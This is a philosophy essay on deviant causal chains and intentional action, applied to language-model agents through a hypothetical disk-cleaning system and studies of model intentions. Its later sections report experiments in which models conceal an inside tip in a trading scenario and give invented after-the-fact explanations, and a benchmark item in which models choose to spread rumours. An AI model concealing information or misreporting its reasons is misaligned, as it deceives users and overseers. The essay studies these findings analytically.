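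The full definition also covers agents with several reasons. In one of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. No single benefit would have been enough to make her give. The definition therefore requires a set of outcomes that together satisfy the inequality, where no smaller part of the set satisfies it. Alice intended all three benefits. She also started to receive the charity's newsletter, but she didn't intend that.

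This definition gives a doubtful answer to Davidson's Challenge when each reason would have been enough by itself. Suppose that Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, either of which would be worth the trip, but he goes only for the haircut. If only the haircut were guaranteed even if he stayed home, he would still do better to go, for the soda. Staying home would be as good only if both were guaranteed, so the definition implies that he intended to get both. The definition depends on what would have been worth doing given everything he wanted, so it doesn't identify which of those wants moved him, which is what Davidson asked.

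Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, under their definition, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, this means that both occurred and that the outcome would not have occurred without the decision. For example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to steer into the mines anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause it to do so.

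The theorem helps less with deviance than it may seem to. It concerns the link between decision and outcome, but the deviance in the climber's case occurs between his reason and the movement of his hands. The theorem also concerns causes in the agent's model, which may differ from what happens in the world. The paper distinguishes the intention with which someone acts, which is its subject, from acting intentionally.

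### Testing language models for intentions

Researchers seldom know what a system values or believes, so the paper adds a behavioral version of the definition, under which a system intended an outcome if it changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. One example is a program that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not sufficient reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

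Ward and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-4. A user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user also wrote that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a caution about allergies. By the behavioral definition, it had intended to get the user to seek emergency help.

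Another of the paper's examples includes a comparison that bears on whether any extra sentence would have changed the answer. The researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit when the user asked about breakfast, and stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept hinting. However, these are single conversations, and the model's answers may vary between runs.

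Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the test into a benchmark. They used GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions, each with a statement that guarantees the outcome of an answer. If a model advised someone with a headache to take a painkiller, for example, the statement would be that the person has already taken one. A model scored a point for helpful intent if it first chose a helpful answer and then, given the statement, switched to a different helpful one. To reduce the effect of chance, they set the temperature to 0 and averaged over many questions. Larger models scored higher within each family, and several of the largest had near-perfect scores.

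The benchmark also measured whether models would take unethical steps toward a goal. In one question, a user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their superior. One answer is to spread rumours about the superior. In a second version, the user is not limited to that job. Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for unethical intent, but it typically chose the unethical answer in both versions. It scored low because its choice did not depend on whether the rumours would serve the goal. A low score on such a test can therefore mean that a model behaves badly regardless of its goal.

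Another weakness of the behavioral test is that almost anything that responds to its surroundings can pass it. A thermostat stops heating if sunshine warms the room, so the test implies that it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioral definition covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with their original definition only for a system that chooses the best policy under every change to its environment, and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 roughly fits this description, but concede that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model of the world in a near-optimal way. Newer models work through long tasks far more reliably, which brings them closer to fitting the description, but being good at a task is still far from being optimal under every change.

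### Backup causes

A condition about what would have happened otherwise can give the wrong result when something else would have produced the same act. Suppose a script on the disk-space machine checks the model's command before it runs. If the command names any folder but "old_exports", the script replaces that name with "old_exports". The model has the goal of deleting "old_exports" and writes the correct command, so the script changes nothing. Yet if the model had had any other goal, the same folder would still have been deleted. The deletion therefore fails the test of sensitivity, although the chain that led to it was ordinary.

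Peacocke's wording works better here than the simple counterfactual. He asked for a function in the explanation of what actually happened, and the script has no part in that explanation. A researcher can therefore disable the idle script, vary the goal, and see whether the command varies with it. This is easy with a separate script, but harder when the backup is inside the network, where another group of components may take over as soon as the researcher disturbs the first.

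Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, considers a backup that does intervene. He thinks actions come from a mechanism that responds to a person's reasons, has been shaped by training and habit, and works without the person being directly aware of it. A neuroscientist might make this mechanism respond to a desire it would otherwise have ignored. Magill calls the result "quasi-acting" because the behavior is cut off from the person's character. The neuroscientist might instead take account of the mechanism's established pattern and bring about exactly what would have happened without interference. The person's past habits then still have their usual effect, but through someone else's actions.

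### A second agent who passes on every detail

Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain and produces the intended movement poses the same problem in a purer form. If the patient had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one, so the movement is fully sensitive to the patient's intention. Peacocke still denied that the patient acts, and simply added a rule that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions.

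*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes this rule as arbitrary, and the rule also seems to exclude too much. In an example from John Bishop, a patient's nerves have been cut, and an assistant holds together the wires that bridge the gap. The causal chain runs through the assistant's intentional act, but the patient surely moves her own arm.

Bishop's repair, in *Natural Agency* (1989), was to ask where the feedback goes. During most actions, signals about the position of the limbs and the state of the muscles return to the brain, which uses them to regulate the movement. In the neurophysiologist's case they go to the neurophysiologist. In the assistant's case they go to the patient. Bishop's definition, slightly simplified, is that a person performs a basic intentional action if and only if:

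1. She has a basic intention to do it.
2. This intention causes the matching behavior through a mechanism that satisfies the sensitivity condition.
3. If the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to her own central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

Bishop called this the "Final Breakthrough". *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that it fails because the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient as faithfully as he passes on her intentions. Both brains would receive the signal, so its destination would no longer distinguish his case from the assistant's. Bishop cannot reply that feedback must not go through a second person, because he allows outgoing signals to do so.

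The third condition also excludes nothing when a movement involves no feedback, as with a snap of the fingers. If the neurophysiologist produced the snap with a single burst of stimulation, the definition would count it as the patient's action, even though the patient has no more control over it than over the slower movements.

False feedback raises a further objection. Suppose mirrors and fake images give a woman what she takes to be a view of her own hand. She uses it to try to control her movements and happens to move exactly as she intends. All three conditions hold, yet the match is an accident. Similar deception has been produced in practice. In an experiment that T. I. Nielsen published in 1963, people watched another person's hand copy their movements and strongly believed it was their own. Language-model agents are even easier to deceive. A developer's test software can return the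 message "40 GB freed" after every command, whatever happened on the disk. If the folder has in fact gone, the agent stops because of a message it would have received even if the folder were still there. Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself, but he would then have to say what counts as coming from it in the right way, and the original problem would return.

Sensitivity may distinguish the two helpers better than feedback does, if we also apply it to the helper's intentions. The assistant intends only to hold the wires, and that intention doesn't determine whether the patient's arm goes up or down. The neurophysiologist intends a particular movement, and if he had intended a different one, the arm would have made it. The details of the movement thus depend on his intention as well as the patient's. A causal theorist could say that a second agent takes over an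 action when the content of their intention shapes it.

This suggests a practical test for a model that carries out another model's plans. Researchers could keep the plan fixed and vary the executing model's own instructions. If the commands it issues change, its own goals are helping to determine what happens; otherwise, it is working like the assistant's wires. Someone who thinks a wholly devoted helper never takes over an action will find the proposal too strict, because even a devoted neurophysiologist has to form an intention with the right details before he can carry it out.

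### Trembling that follows the intention

Magill also describes Harry Frankfurt's case of a man at a party who has to spill his drink to signal the start of a robbery. He is so nervous that his hands tremble and he spills it unintentionally. In the ordinary version, sensitivity excludes this case for the same reason it excludes the climber. The man would have trembled just as much if the signal had been to spill only a few drops.

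But suppose his trembling happened to match his intention. The thought of spilling a few drops makes him shake slightly, the thought of emptying the glass makes him shake violently, and the thought of spilling to the left makes his left side twitch. What he spills then depends on what he intends, and matches it each time. Most people would still hesitate to say he spilled the drink intentionally.

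One response is to test whether the behavior varies with more of the reason's content. His trembling may match the intended amount and direction, but would it also stop if he noticed a policeman at the next table, or wait if the signal had to come after the toast, as an ordinary intentional spill would? The garbled delete command can be modified to raise the same question. If a very strong goal disrupted the network, the name of the target folder might end up among the fragments, so that the goal of deleting "logs" produced a command to delete "logs". Such a command would vary with the folder's name but probably not with the rest of the reason. It would be the same even if the text stated that the folder held somebody's only copy.

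If the trembling also passed these tests, it would be hard to say what was still wrong. It would respond to everything a normal movement responds to, so one might conclude that the man has an odd but effective way of controlling his hands. Anyone who still denies that he acts must think either that sensitivity is not what matters or that it matters why he has it.

### Horst's objection

The second thought is close to an objection David Horst raises in *Actions and accidents* (2015). Horst observes that when people act intentionally, it is no accident that they are doing what they intend to do. He argues that the causal theory is, for systematic reasons, ill-equipped to explain this.

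The objection can arise for the trembling man, whose movements could match his intentions across many possible cases, as sensitivity requires, and still do so by accident. A causal theorist might add that the mechanism must be reliable, but its reliability could also be an accident. On the causal theory, an intention and a movement are separate things, and the movement is an action only if the two are related in the right way. Each new condition describes that relation more fully, but it seems possible each time that the intention and the movement meet the condition by luck.

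Horst proposes instead that intentions are an unusual sort of cause, because representing its effect is part of what makes an intention the cause it is. On this view, we should not first find a cause and then check whether its content matches what it produces. The climber's wish, by contrast, makes him nervous much as a loud noise might. The wish represents what follows, but this is not essential to how it works.

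Markus Schlosser tries to reach a similar result within the causal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that in deviant cases the mental state causes the movement, but not in virtue of its content. This meets part of Horst's point, since it is no longer enough for a fitting state to cause a fitting event. But the causal theorist must still explain what it is for a state to cause something in virtue of its content, and if the answer is sensitivity, the case of the trembling man is a problem again.

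A causal theorist can also appeal to the mechanism's history. Infants reach for things clumsily, and the connections that bring the hand to the object survive because they succeed, so it is no accident that an adult's hand goes where she intends. Training could do the same for a language model if it strengthened whatever made commands match the goals that the model represented. But training rewards output that scores well, and a model might score well because its commands match the user's request, without any goal of its own in between. The history would then explain why the command fits the request but leave open whether it fits an intention.

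Horst's view raises a difficulty for experiments as well. To show that a pattern of activations causes a command, researchers first identify the pattern and then discover its effects, a separation that Horst rejects. Steering and patching can show that replacing one goal with another changes the command to match, but not that representing the command is essential to the pattern's being the kind of cause it is. If Horst is right, no number of such results would establish intentional action in a network or a human brain without some further way of understanding what the results are about.

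### Changes of wording and changes of content

Sensitivity requires an act to change when the content of the reason changes, and presumably to stay the same otherwise. Language models often fail the second requirement. For example, a model may issue different commands when told to "free up space" than when told to "make some room."

Suppose that, in the three-folder example, each request can be worded in 20 equally likely ways, and the software always takes the most probable token, so its output involves no random draw. The system deletes the right folder with 18 of the wordings, one wrong folder with the 19th, and the other wrong folder with the 20th. Averaged over wordings, the probabilities are again 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the mutual information between goal and output is again about 1.02 bits. This figure is therefore the same whether the errors come from a random draw or from the wording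 of the request.

The difference between the two systems still matters to the causal theory. A random draw makes the goal's effect less reliable without replacing it with the effect of something else. In the second system, the phrasing determines whether the goal has its proper effect, so a feature of the text that gives no reason to delete anything partly explains the deletion. In the 18 good cases, the command may still depend on the goal in the right way, just as a person who misreads bad handwriting may read clear handwriting correctly. If a typical request worked with only half of the possible wordings, it would be more natural to say that the system responds to certain phrases, some of which happen to occur in requests to free up space.

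It is not always obvious which changes of wording are irrelevant. "Free up space now" has nearly the same content as "free up space", but the added word may be a good reason to skip a slow backup. Any sentence that researchers add to a prompt can change several things at once. In another example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. The paper offers two other readings. The addition may have changed GPT-4's beliefs, if it had not connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. Or it may have changed GPT-4's goals, if the name shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

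A fair test of sensitivity would therefore vary wording and content separately. Researchers could word each request in many ways and check whether the commands differ more between requests than between wordings of the same request. A reason includes a belief as well as a goal, so they could also vary the belief, by stating in various ways that "old_exports" is leftover output or that it is somebody's only copy. And they could keep the text fixed and swap one internal pattern for another, so that wording could not explain any change in the command. If the command changed with the content, stayed the same across wordings, and followed the swapped pattern, a lucky match would be a poor explanation of the deletion.

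## Action as the exercise of a competence

When an agent's acts keep matching its intentions as circumstances change, we usually credit skill rather than luck. Some philosophers build this contrast into the causal theory. They propose that an intention causes an act in the right way when the act's success manifests the agent's competence, which is a disposition to succeed at acts of that kind.

### Sosa's archer

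The philosopher Ernest Sosa assesses an archer's shot in three ways. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Sosa used this scheme to explain knowledge, and in *Mind-World Relations* (2015) he extended it to perception and intentional action. *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations* (Hazlett, 2015) summarizes Sosa's account of action as the view that someone acts when what she does manifests her competence to do it. A waiter meets this condition if he startles his boss on purpose, but not if he startles her by accidentally dropping a tray.

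A shot can be both accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The archer's skill helped cause the hit, since a badly aimed arrow would have landed somewhere else. But Sosa denies that the hit manifests her skill, because it depended on lucky gusts. This is consequential deviance, as in the wild pigs case.

The climber has a competence too, since he can open his hands whenever he likes. When his nerves loosen his grip, his hands open as they would if he were using that competence, but he is not exercising it, even if he had just formed an intention to let go. Similarly, the disk-space system may be good at writing delete commands. But when an overactive goal garbles its output and one fragment happens to be a delete command, the deletion is not an exercise of that ability.

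### Control as repeatable success

These verdicts rely on our judgment about which ability was at work. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) tries to replace that judgment with something measurable. His example is Frankie, a batter who hits the tee more often than the ball in practice. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. His intention caused the home run, but we doubt he could do it again. If the pitch had been slightly faster or higher, he would almost certainly have missed.

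Shepherd therefore measures an agent's control by its rate of success over many attempts:

control = successes ÷ attempts, across a well-selected set of circumstances in which the agent has the same plan

Suppose Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, 0.46 for coming within an inch and 0.82 for coming within five. The set of circumstances has to be large enough that adding more would not change the measured control much, and whoever selects the set has to specify what stays fixed and what varies.

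From this Shepherd derives an account of the right way. In simplified form, a plan causes behavior non-deviantly if and only if:

1. The behavior matches the plan about as well as the agent's behavior normally does in circumstances like these.
2. It comes about through causal pathways that lead to such a match often enough in those circumstances.
3. The plan is among its causes.

Frankie fails the first condition. Shepherd argues in an earlier paper, *The Contours of Control*, that the climber and the gunman fail it too, because agents who produced behavior through nerves or stampeding pigs would rarely succeed.

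The account handles some cases that are difficult for the sensitivity condition. Erasmus Mayr imagines a man who can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, and another man who cannot wiggle his but whose intention to do so happens to make them move. Neither man's movement varies with the details of his intention, yet only the first man acts. Shepherd can distinguish them because only the first man could do it again.

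The account also allows for chance. In Shepherd's example, Dwight makes half of his free throws. If the same causal pathways lead to a basket on one throw and a miss on the next, and the throws differ only by random noise, he exercised the same degree of control both times. Likewise, a language model would exercise the same degree of control in two runs if its probabilities were identical in both and the software happened to draw the right folder's name in one and a wrong name in the other.

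However, on this account some odd successes count as non-deviant. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin so that any movement will make it fall. Its intentions produce only random movements, but whenever it intends to fall, it falls. He accepts that the intention causes the fall non-deviantly, since the angel planned simply to fall and carries out that plan reliably. By the same reasoning, a climber whose nervousness always opened his hands when he intended to let go would be letting go non-deviantly, provided his plan included nothing more specific. Most people would resist that conclusion. Shepherd can tolerate some conflict with intuition because he aims to construct a useful concept, not to analyze the ordinary one.

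### The parts of a competence in a network

Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts. Its seat is the agent's basic skill, its shape is the condition the agent is in, and its situation is the surroundings in which the skill operates. A driver who falls asleep keeps her skill but is in no shape to drive, and an icy road can defeat her even when she is wide awake. A trained network has rough counterparts:

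| Part | Driver | Disk-space system |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Her skill at driving | The weights, which stay fixed during use |
| Shape | Being awake and sober | The prompt and the activations computed from it |
| Situation | A working car and passable roads | Working tools, accurate listings and tasks within the range that training prepared it for |

The division helps diagnose failures. If the system deletes the wrong folder because a researcher has added a strong pattern to its activations, its weights are unaffected but it is out of shape. If it deletes the wrong folder because a tool returned a false listing, the fault lies in the situation. If it never learned to tell leftover output from data in use, it lacks the skill.

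The prompt fits the scheme less neatly because someone other than the system usually writes it, whereas sobriety is a condition of the driver herself. The prompt can also supply part of the skill. If the administrator names the folder to delete, the choice of folder manifests her competence, and the system contributes only its ability to write a valid command. The system has to choose what to delete if she asks only for more space.

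Shepherd doubts that anyone has a skill independently of all circumstances. On his view, we can't say whether a model can find leftover folders until we specify the prompts, tools and disks. He would also expect the answer to vary with them. An agent's control over one goal might be 0.8 in one set of circumstances, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third, and averaging these figures could hide why they differ. A model that does well with one style of prompt and badly with another would show this kind of variation.

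### Memorized answers and general ability

A high score does not show which competence produced it. Millière and Buckner apply cognitive scientists' distinction between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying capacity. A model can perform better than its competence warrants if the test questions, or similar ones, were in its training data, or if a superficial pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. It can also perform worse if something unrelated to the capacity interferes.

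In 1981, Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that is the extreme case of performance without the relevant competence. It converses intelligently by looking up each remark in a huge database of possible exchanges and giving the stored reply. Language models are not Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite work from 2025 in which Padmakumar and colleagues found that models produce text absent from their training data, and Morris and colleagues found that models can memorize only a limited amount.

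Some sceptics accept this but hold that models succeed only on tasks close to their training examples. These sceptics can point to cases in which a superficial change in a task's wording or structure makes performance collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test offers the disk-space system three folders, of which one is leftover output. It picks the right one in 96 out of 100 tests taken from public tutorials, but in only 60 out of 100 new tests of equal difficulty. Guessing alone would give about 33. If the system either recognizes the leftover folder or guesses, the share of new tests in which it recognizes the folder, g, follows from its score:

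0.60 = g + (1 − g) / 3, so g = 0.40

The system therefore recognizes the leftover folder in 40 of the new tests and guesses correctly in another 20. With the same ability and luck, it would have had about 60 successes on the tutorials, so something else, probably memory, accounts for the other 36. The figures don't show what produced any particular success, because the system may have relied on memory in tests it could have solved without it.

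A stricter test controls the model's training data. Ahuja and colleagues (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner describe, trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two, which they could not have copied from the training text. In an earlier study, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at making verbs agree. Together these findings suggest that models can acquire a general competence in grammar and that a particular internal state contributes to its exercise. The same may not hold for choosing folders, since competence in one domain is poor evidence of competence in another.

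An act done from memory can still be intentional. A pianist who plays a sonata by heart plays it intentionally and manifests a competence, though not the ability to sight-read. If the system recalls a command from a tutorial and issues it to free space, the deletion could also manifest a competence, but the system would only appear to have worked out which folder was disposable. If the goal of freeing space played no part in the recall, the command would be closer to a trained reflex.

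### Whose competence a trained model has

Even if a language model's good commands come from a general ability, the competence they manifest may belong to the people who wrote its training text, who knew how to manage disks. Similarly, when a recording of a sonata sounds good, we credit the pianist, not the loudspeaker. This argument takes the view that language models are like libraries, which transmit what people wrote, and extends it to skill.

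A pianist's pupil can respond to a new situation, such as a request from the audience for a slower tempo, but a recording of the pianist cannot. Millière and Buckner note that plausible chess moves are unimpressive from a model whose training data contained thousands of games. If the model also played well from positions unlike any in those games, it would be more like the pupil. The models that Ahuja and colleagues trained also resemble the pupil, because they applied a pattern from human text to kinds of sentences that the text did not include.

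Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a network trained to predict the next token can do nothing else, because this treats the training objective as a complete description of what the network does. Further training also gives models objectives other than prediction. Human skills also come from outside the person, since most drivers learned from instructors. After the lessons, the skill belongs to the pupil, who can drive without the instructor and in towns the instructor never visited.

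Shepherd defines control without reference to how the agent acquired it, so a model that reliably carries out its plans in varied circumstances has control even if it learned only from experts' examples. It does not follow that the plans are the model's own. Someone might accept that training gives a model a competence at freeing space and still hold that the goal of freeing space belongs only to the administrator.

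### What "manifests" adds to "in the right way"

Sosa holds that a competence causes a success in the right way when the success manifests the competence. His critics can object that "manifests" merely restates "in the right way". Hazlett explains that "in the right way" leaves philosophers dissatisfied because it may mean only that an action is caused in the way that actions are caused. "Manifests" would be no better if we could recognize a manifested competence only by first deciding that the agent had acted intentionally.

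Sosa replies that manifestation is a primitive relation, one we grasp by intuition and can't define in other terms. He gives the example of a fragile glass that is about to hit the floor when someone zaps it with a ray powerful enough to shatter an iron dumbbell. The glass was fragile and it shattered, but the shattering did not manifest its fragility. This reply has some force because we recognize the difference in a case that doesn't involve action, so "manifests" cannot just be another name for "causes intentionally."

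The difference is harder to recognize in a network. As Hazlett reads Sosa, unstated conventions about what is normal determine when something manifests a disposition, much as conventions determine what is polite. Communities maintain these conventions because they help people decide whom to praise, blame and trust. But no community has settled which conditions are normal for a language model. Engineers might treat steering as normal in a product that always uses it and as interference in one that does not. By these conventions, the same command could count as an action in the first product but not in the second.

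Shepherd and Sosa disagree about an archer named Robin. The wind blows his arrow off course, but its tail grazes a tree, which puts it back on target. In Robin's surroundings, this always happens. Sosa denies that Robin hits the target intentionally. Shepherd thinks that he does, and that we hesitate to say so because we wrongly imagine that the wind might have blown differently. Ordinary computing gives Shepherd some support. Software often encrypts a command before sending it and decrypts it at the other end, and people still seem to act intentionally when they delete a file on a distant machine this way. A defender of Sosa could answer that engineers designed this process to deliver the command, whereas nobody planted the tree to correct Robin's arrow.

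Shepherd's account is less open to the charge of circularity, though not immune. Scott Sehon suspects that a similar theory, by Jesús Aguilar, tacitly reintroduces purposes through the word "reliable". He argues that Aguilar's condition concerns what the agent would have done in other circumstances, even with different mental states, and so amounts to requiring that the agent be sensitive to reasons. Shepherd answers that his own account holds the agent's plan fixed and asks how often behavior matches it. But researchers still have to select the circumstances, and if they do so by asking where the agent's successes look intentional, the account becomes circular again. They can avoid this by modelling the actual circumstances first and accepting the result, even when it is as odd as the one about the angel.

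Wayne Wu uses human psychology to explain how an intention causes behavior in the right way. He argues that an agent faces many possible targets and responses, and that an intention controls behavior by directing attention to link one target with one response. Wu requires this link to be "appropriate", but Shepherd objects that Wu thereby assumes what he should explain, since an intention could also direct attention deviantly. An engineer who found the components in a network that link goals with commands would face the same objection.

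Some philosophers hope to explain manifestation through causal powers. Shepherd reports John Hyman's argument that deviant chains are a problem for Hume's theory of causation, not for the causal theory of action. If causes work by exercising powers, the problem is supposed to disappear. Buckareff similarly treats a causal process as a group of powers that manifest together to produce an outcome. On this view, the climber's wish exercised its power to unnerve him, but he did not exercise his power to open his hands at will. The difference is then a fact about what happened on the rope and does not depend on convention.

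In *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, Gómez Alonso (2021) raises the related question of whether knowledge manifests powers in the actual world or depends on what happens in similar possible worlds. For action, the answer determines what repeated trials can establish. If being caused in the right way consists in the exercise of actual powers, a high success rate is only evidence of which power was at work on a given occasion. If it consists in success across similar possibilities, the trials measure it directly.

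The appeal to powers still needs an independent way to identify the power to act at will. Defining it as "the power whose exercise is intentional action" would make the account circular again. For a network, researchers might first find the components that turn represented goals into fitting commands across many tasks, and then check whether those components produced the command in question. This would distinguish the garbled deletion from an ordinary one without first deciding whether either was intentional. It would not show that the ordinary deletion was intentional, because a network can have such components without the goals being its own.

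### Competence without intention

A healthy stomach can digest many kinds of meals, and its success manifests a disposition to break down food, but people do not digest food intentionally. Shepherd makes a similar point about control, a term that engineers and biologists apply to many systems that are not agents. The early stages of human vision, for example, are plausibly under control, but the person who sees does not exercise that control. A theory of action therefore needs an intention or some similar state as well as a competence.

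Shepherd requires that this state set out a goal, that it help achieve that goal partly because its content sets out a way to do so, and that it belong to the agent rather than to a subsystem. He relies on an intuitive understanding of the last requirement, which is harder to apply to a network than to a person. A language model may close every bracket it opens in a command, however long the command or unfamiliar the task. This is a robust competence, but it may involve no intention to close brackets. The competence could contribute to an intentional deletion, as a sense of balance contributes to someone's walk to the barber's shop, but only if some state of the system as a whole represented the deletion as something to be done.

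## Whether all language-model behavior is deviant, and whether human action would pass the same test

Suppose the disk-space system has a state that represents the deletion as something to be done, and this state helps cause the command. A sceptic can still object that nobody built the network to carry out intentions. Training adjusted its weights to predict text and earn high scores, so any path from a goal to a command exists only because it improved predictions or scores. On this view, even the system's sensible commands succeed by luck, like the garbled output that happened to delete the right folder.

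The following argument is a reconstruction of this objection, not a quotation from any one philosopher:

1. An output is an action only if states that rationalize it cause it in the right way.
2. In a language model, training shaped every route from such states to outputs, and shaped it to continue text or earn reward.
3. A route shaped for that purpose is not the right way.
4. Therefore, no output of a language model is an action.

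Premise 1 is the causal theory itself. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends something close to premise 2. He describes how models learn to predict the next token of human-written text, and concludes that their competence comes from recognizing patterns rather than grasping meaning. He says the same of models that reason step by step, because they produce their reasoning the same way. He also comes close to premise 3 when he argues that, because statistical correlations govern what models do, they do not respond to reasons.

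Emily Bender and colleagues offered another basis for premise 3 in 2021. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), Bender's group argued that a model's text cannot express an intention to communicate, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Keshet concluded that language models are not morally responsible, and Bender's group was concerned with whether the models understand language; neither was writing about deviant causal chains.

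### Derived intentionality

Keshet would also reject the reconstruction's assumption that a model has states that rationalize its output. He distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog however anyone else interprets it, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's display is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the display is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet thinks that language models, like the thermometer, have only derived intentionality.

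If he is right, the pattern of activations labelled "free up space" is about disk space only for the researchers who labelled it. The system then has no reason for deleting the folder, so the question of whether a reason caused the deletion in the right way doesn't arise. His argument leads to the same conclusion as the reconstruction without appealing to deviance.

Functionalists reply that a state is about something because of its role in the system. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to the system itself. But functionalists such as Fodor also care about what happens between input and output. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Claude's features for Texas with features for California, later parts of the network used the new pattern as standing for a US state, and would have done so even if no researcher had labelled it.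 Nothing inside a thermometer uses its display in this way. Keshet could insist that using a pattern is not the same as finding it meaningful, but he would then need to say what more is required and how we can tell that other people have it.

### Imitated reasoning

Three separate worries about language models support the general argument. One is that they only imitate human reasoning. On this view, the disk-space system writes that the folder looks like leftover output and then writes a command to delete it because people tend to write such things in that order.

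Learning by imitation does not by itself make a causal chain deviant. A child who learns long division by copying a teacher's steps can later use it to split a bill. The deciding factor is whether the model's goal affects what it writes. If the model would write "delete" after any remark about leftover output, whatever its goal, then the goal did not cause the command and the system did not delete the folder for that reason. But the network might have learned to compare folders by imitating people who do, and then the goal could cause the command in an ordinary way.

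Grzankowski and colleagues make a related point, that a model's training leaves nothing for psychology to explain only if the explanation by training competes with the psychological one and is better. Predicting the next token is a general task that includes many specific ones. For example, completing the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a task in logic. A model might or might not learn to reason from such examples, so the way it was trained doesn't settle whether it reasons.

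Explaining a model's behavior by its training also predicts very little, since the explanation fits whatever the model writes. By contrast, the hypothesis that the system chose the folder for its size predicts that it would choose a different one if the sizes changed. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some arguments from training are more convincing. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences could produce similar descriptions without having any experiences, so its descriptions are poor evidence that it has them.

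### Borrowed goals

Another worry is that the system's goals are not its own. The administrator gave it the goal of freeing space, and it tends to do what administrators ask because it was trained to. Shkolnikov compares a model in this position to someone who reads out a misleading script. The reader may deceive the listener, but the plan to deceive came from whoever wrote the script.

As with the waiter and his customer's order, this worry is about whose reason it is, not how the reason causes the output. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, as a passenger gives a self-driving car its destination. They do not think agency requires goals to come from outside, and they point out that current agents already form their own sub-goals. The administrator never mentioned "old_exports", so if the system had the goal of deleting that particular folder, it formed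 the goal itself.

One of Shkolnikov's experiments suggests a more serious problem. In his version of the stock-trading scenario, he gave the trader the objective of maximizing quarterly returns. Concealing the inside tip preserved the gains from the trade in some cases and lost them in others. A model pursuing returns should have become more willing to conceal the tip when this paid and less willing when it didn't. With positively phrased questions, the objective raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment paid and by 3 points when it cost money. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points.

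If this result is sound, the answers in which concealment was profitable may be deviant. They fitted the goal, and the goal helped cause them, but perhaps only because the models associate ambitious traders with secrecy. That association would have encouraged concealment even if it were ruinous, much as the climber's wish loosens his grip whether or not loosening it would get him what he wants. But Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory, because his checks on whether the models represented the payoffs correctly fell below his standard. A model that got the payoffs wrong might have been pursuing returns all along. Evidence of deviance in two models' answers to one kind of question also would not show that every output is deviant.

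### Reasons invented afterwards

The last worry is that models invent their reasons after the fact. In Shkolnikov's experiments, when a random draw had settled a model's choice, its later explanations fitted whatever it had chosen. But when the text had already stated both a choice and a reason, the models reported that reason. An invented explanation is therefore a false self-report, which does not show that the system had no reason or that its reason caused its behavior in a deviant way. Someone who misremembers why she went to the shop may still have gone there for a reason.

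When a model writes its reasoning before it acts, researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced an agent's reasoning partway through with reasoning associated with a different action. When they forced the agent to choose, it gave the new action a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 and the original action 0.13 to 0.17. In a second experiment, adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 percent of cases, while adding a sentence that supported the action the agent already preferred raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

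The text had less influence once the agent strongly preferred an action. Early sentences in a chain of thought may therefore help produce a decision, while later ones mostly accompany one the agent has in effect already made.

### Training on real outcomes

Premise 2 combines two different purposes, continuing text and earning reward. Keshet's account of training deals mainly with the first. He writes that models learn from human text and do not sample their own output during training. This is true of the initial stage but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model typically learns from scores given to its own output.

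The score may depend on a real outcome. Suppose developers train the disk-space system on working disks and reward it only if it frees space without deleting anything that anyone needs. Learning to earn reward is then almost the same as learning to free space safely. If some route through the network turned the goal of freeing space into commands that freed space, training would have strengthened that route because it succeeded.

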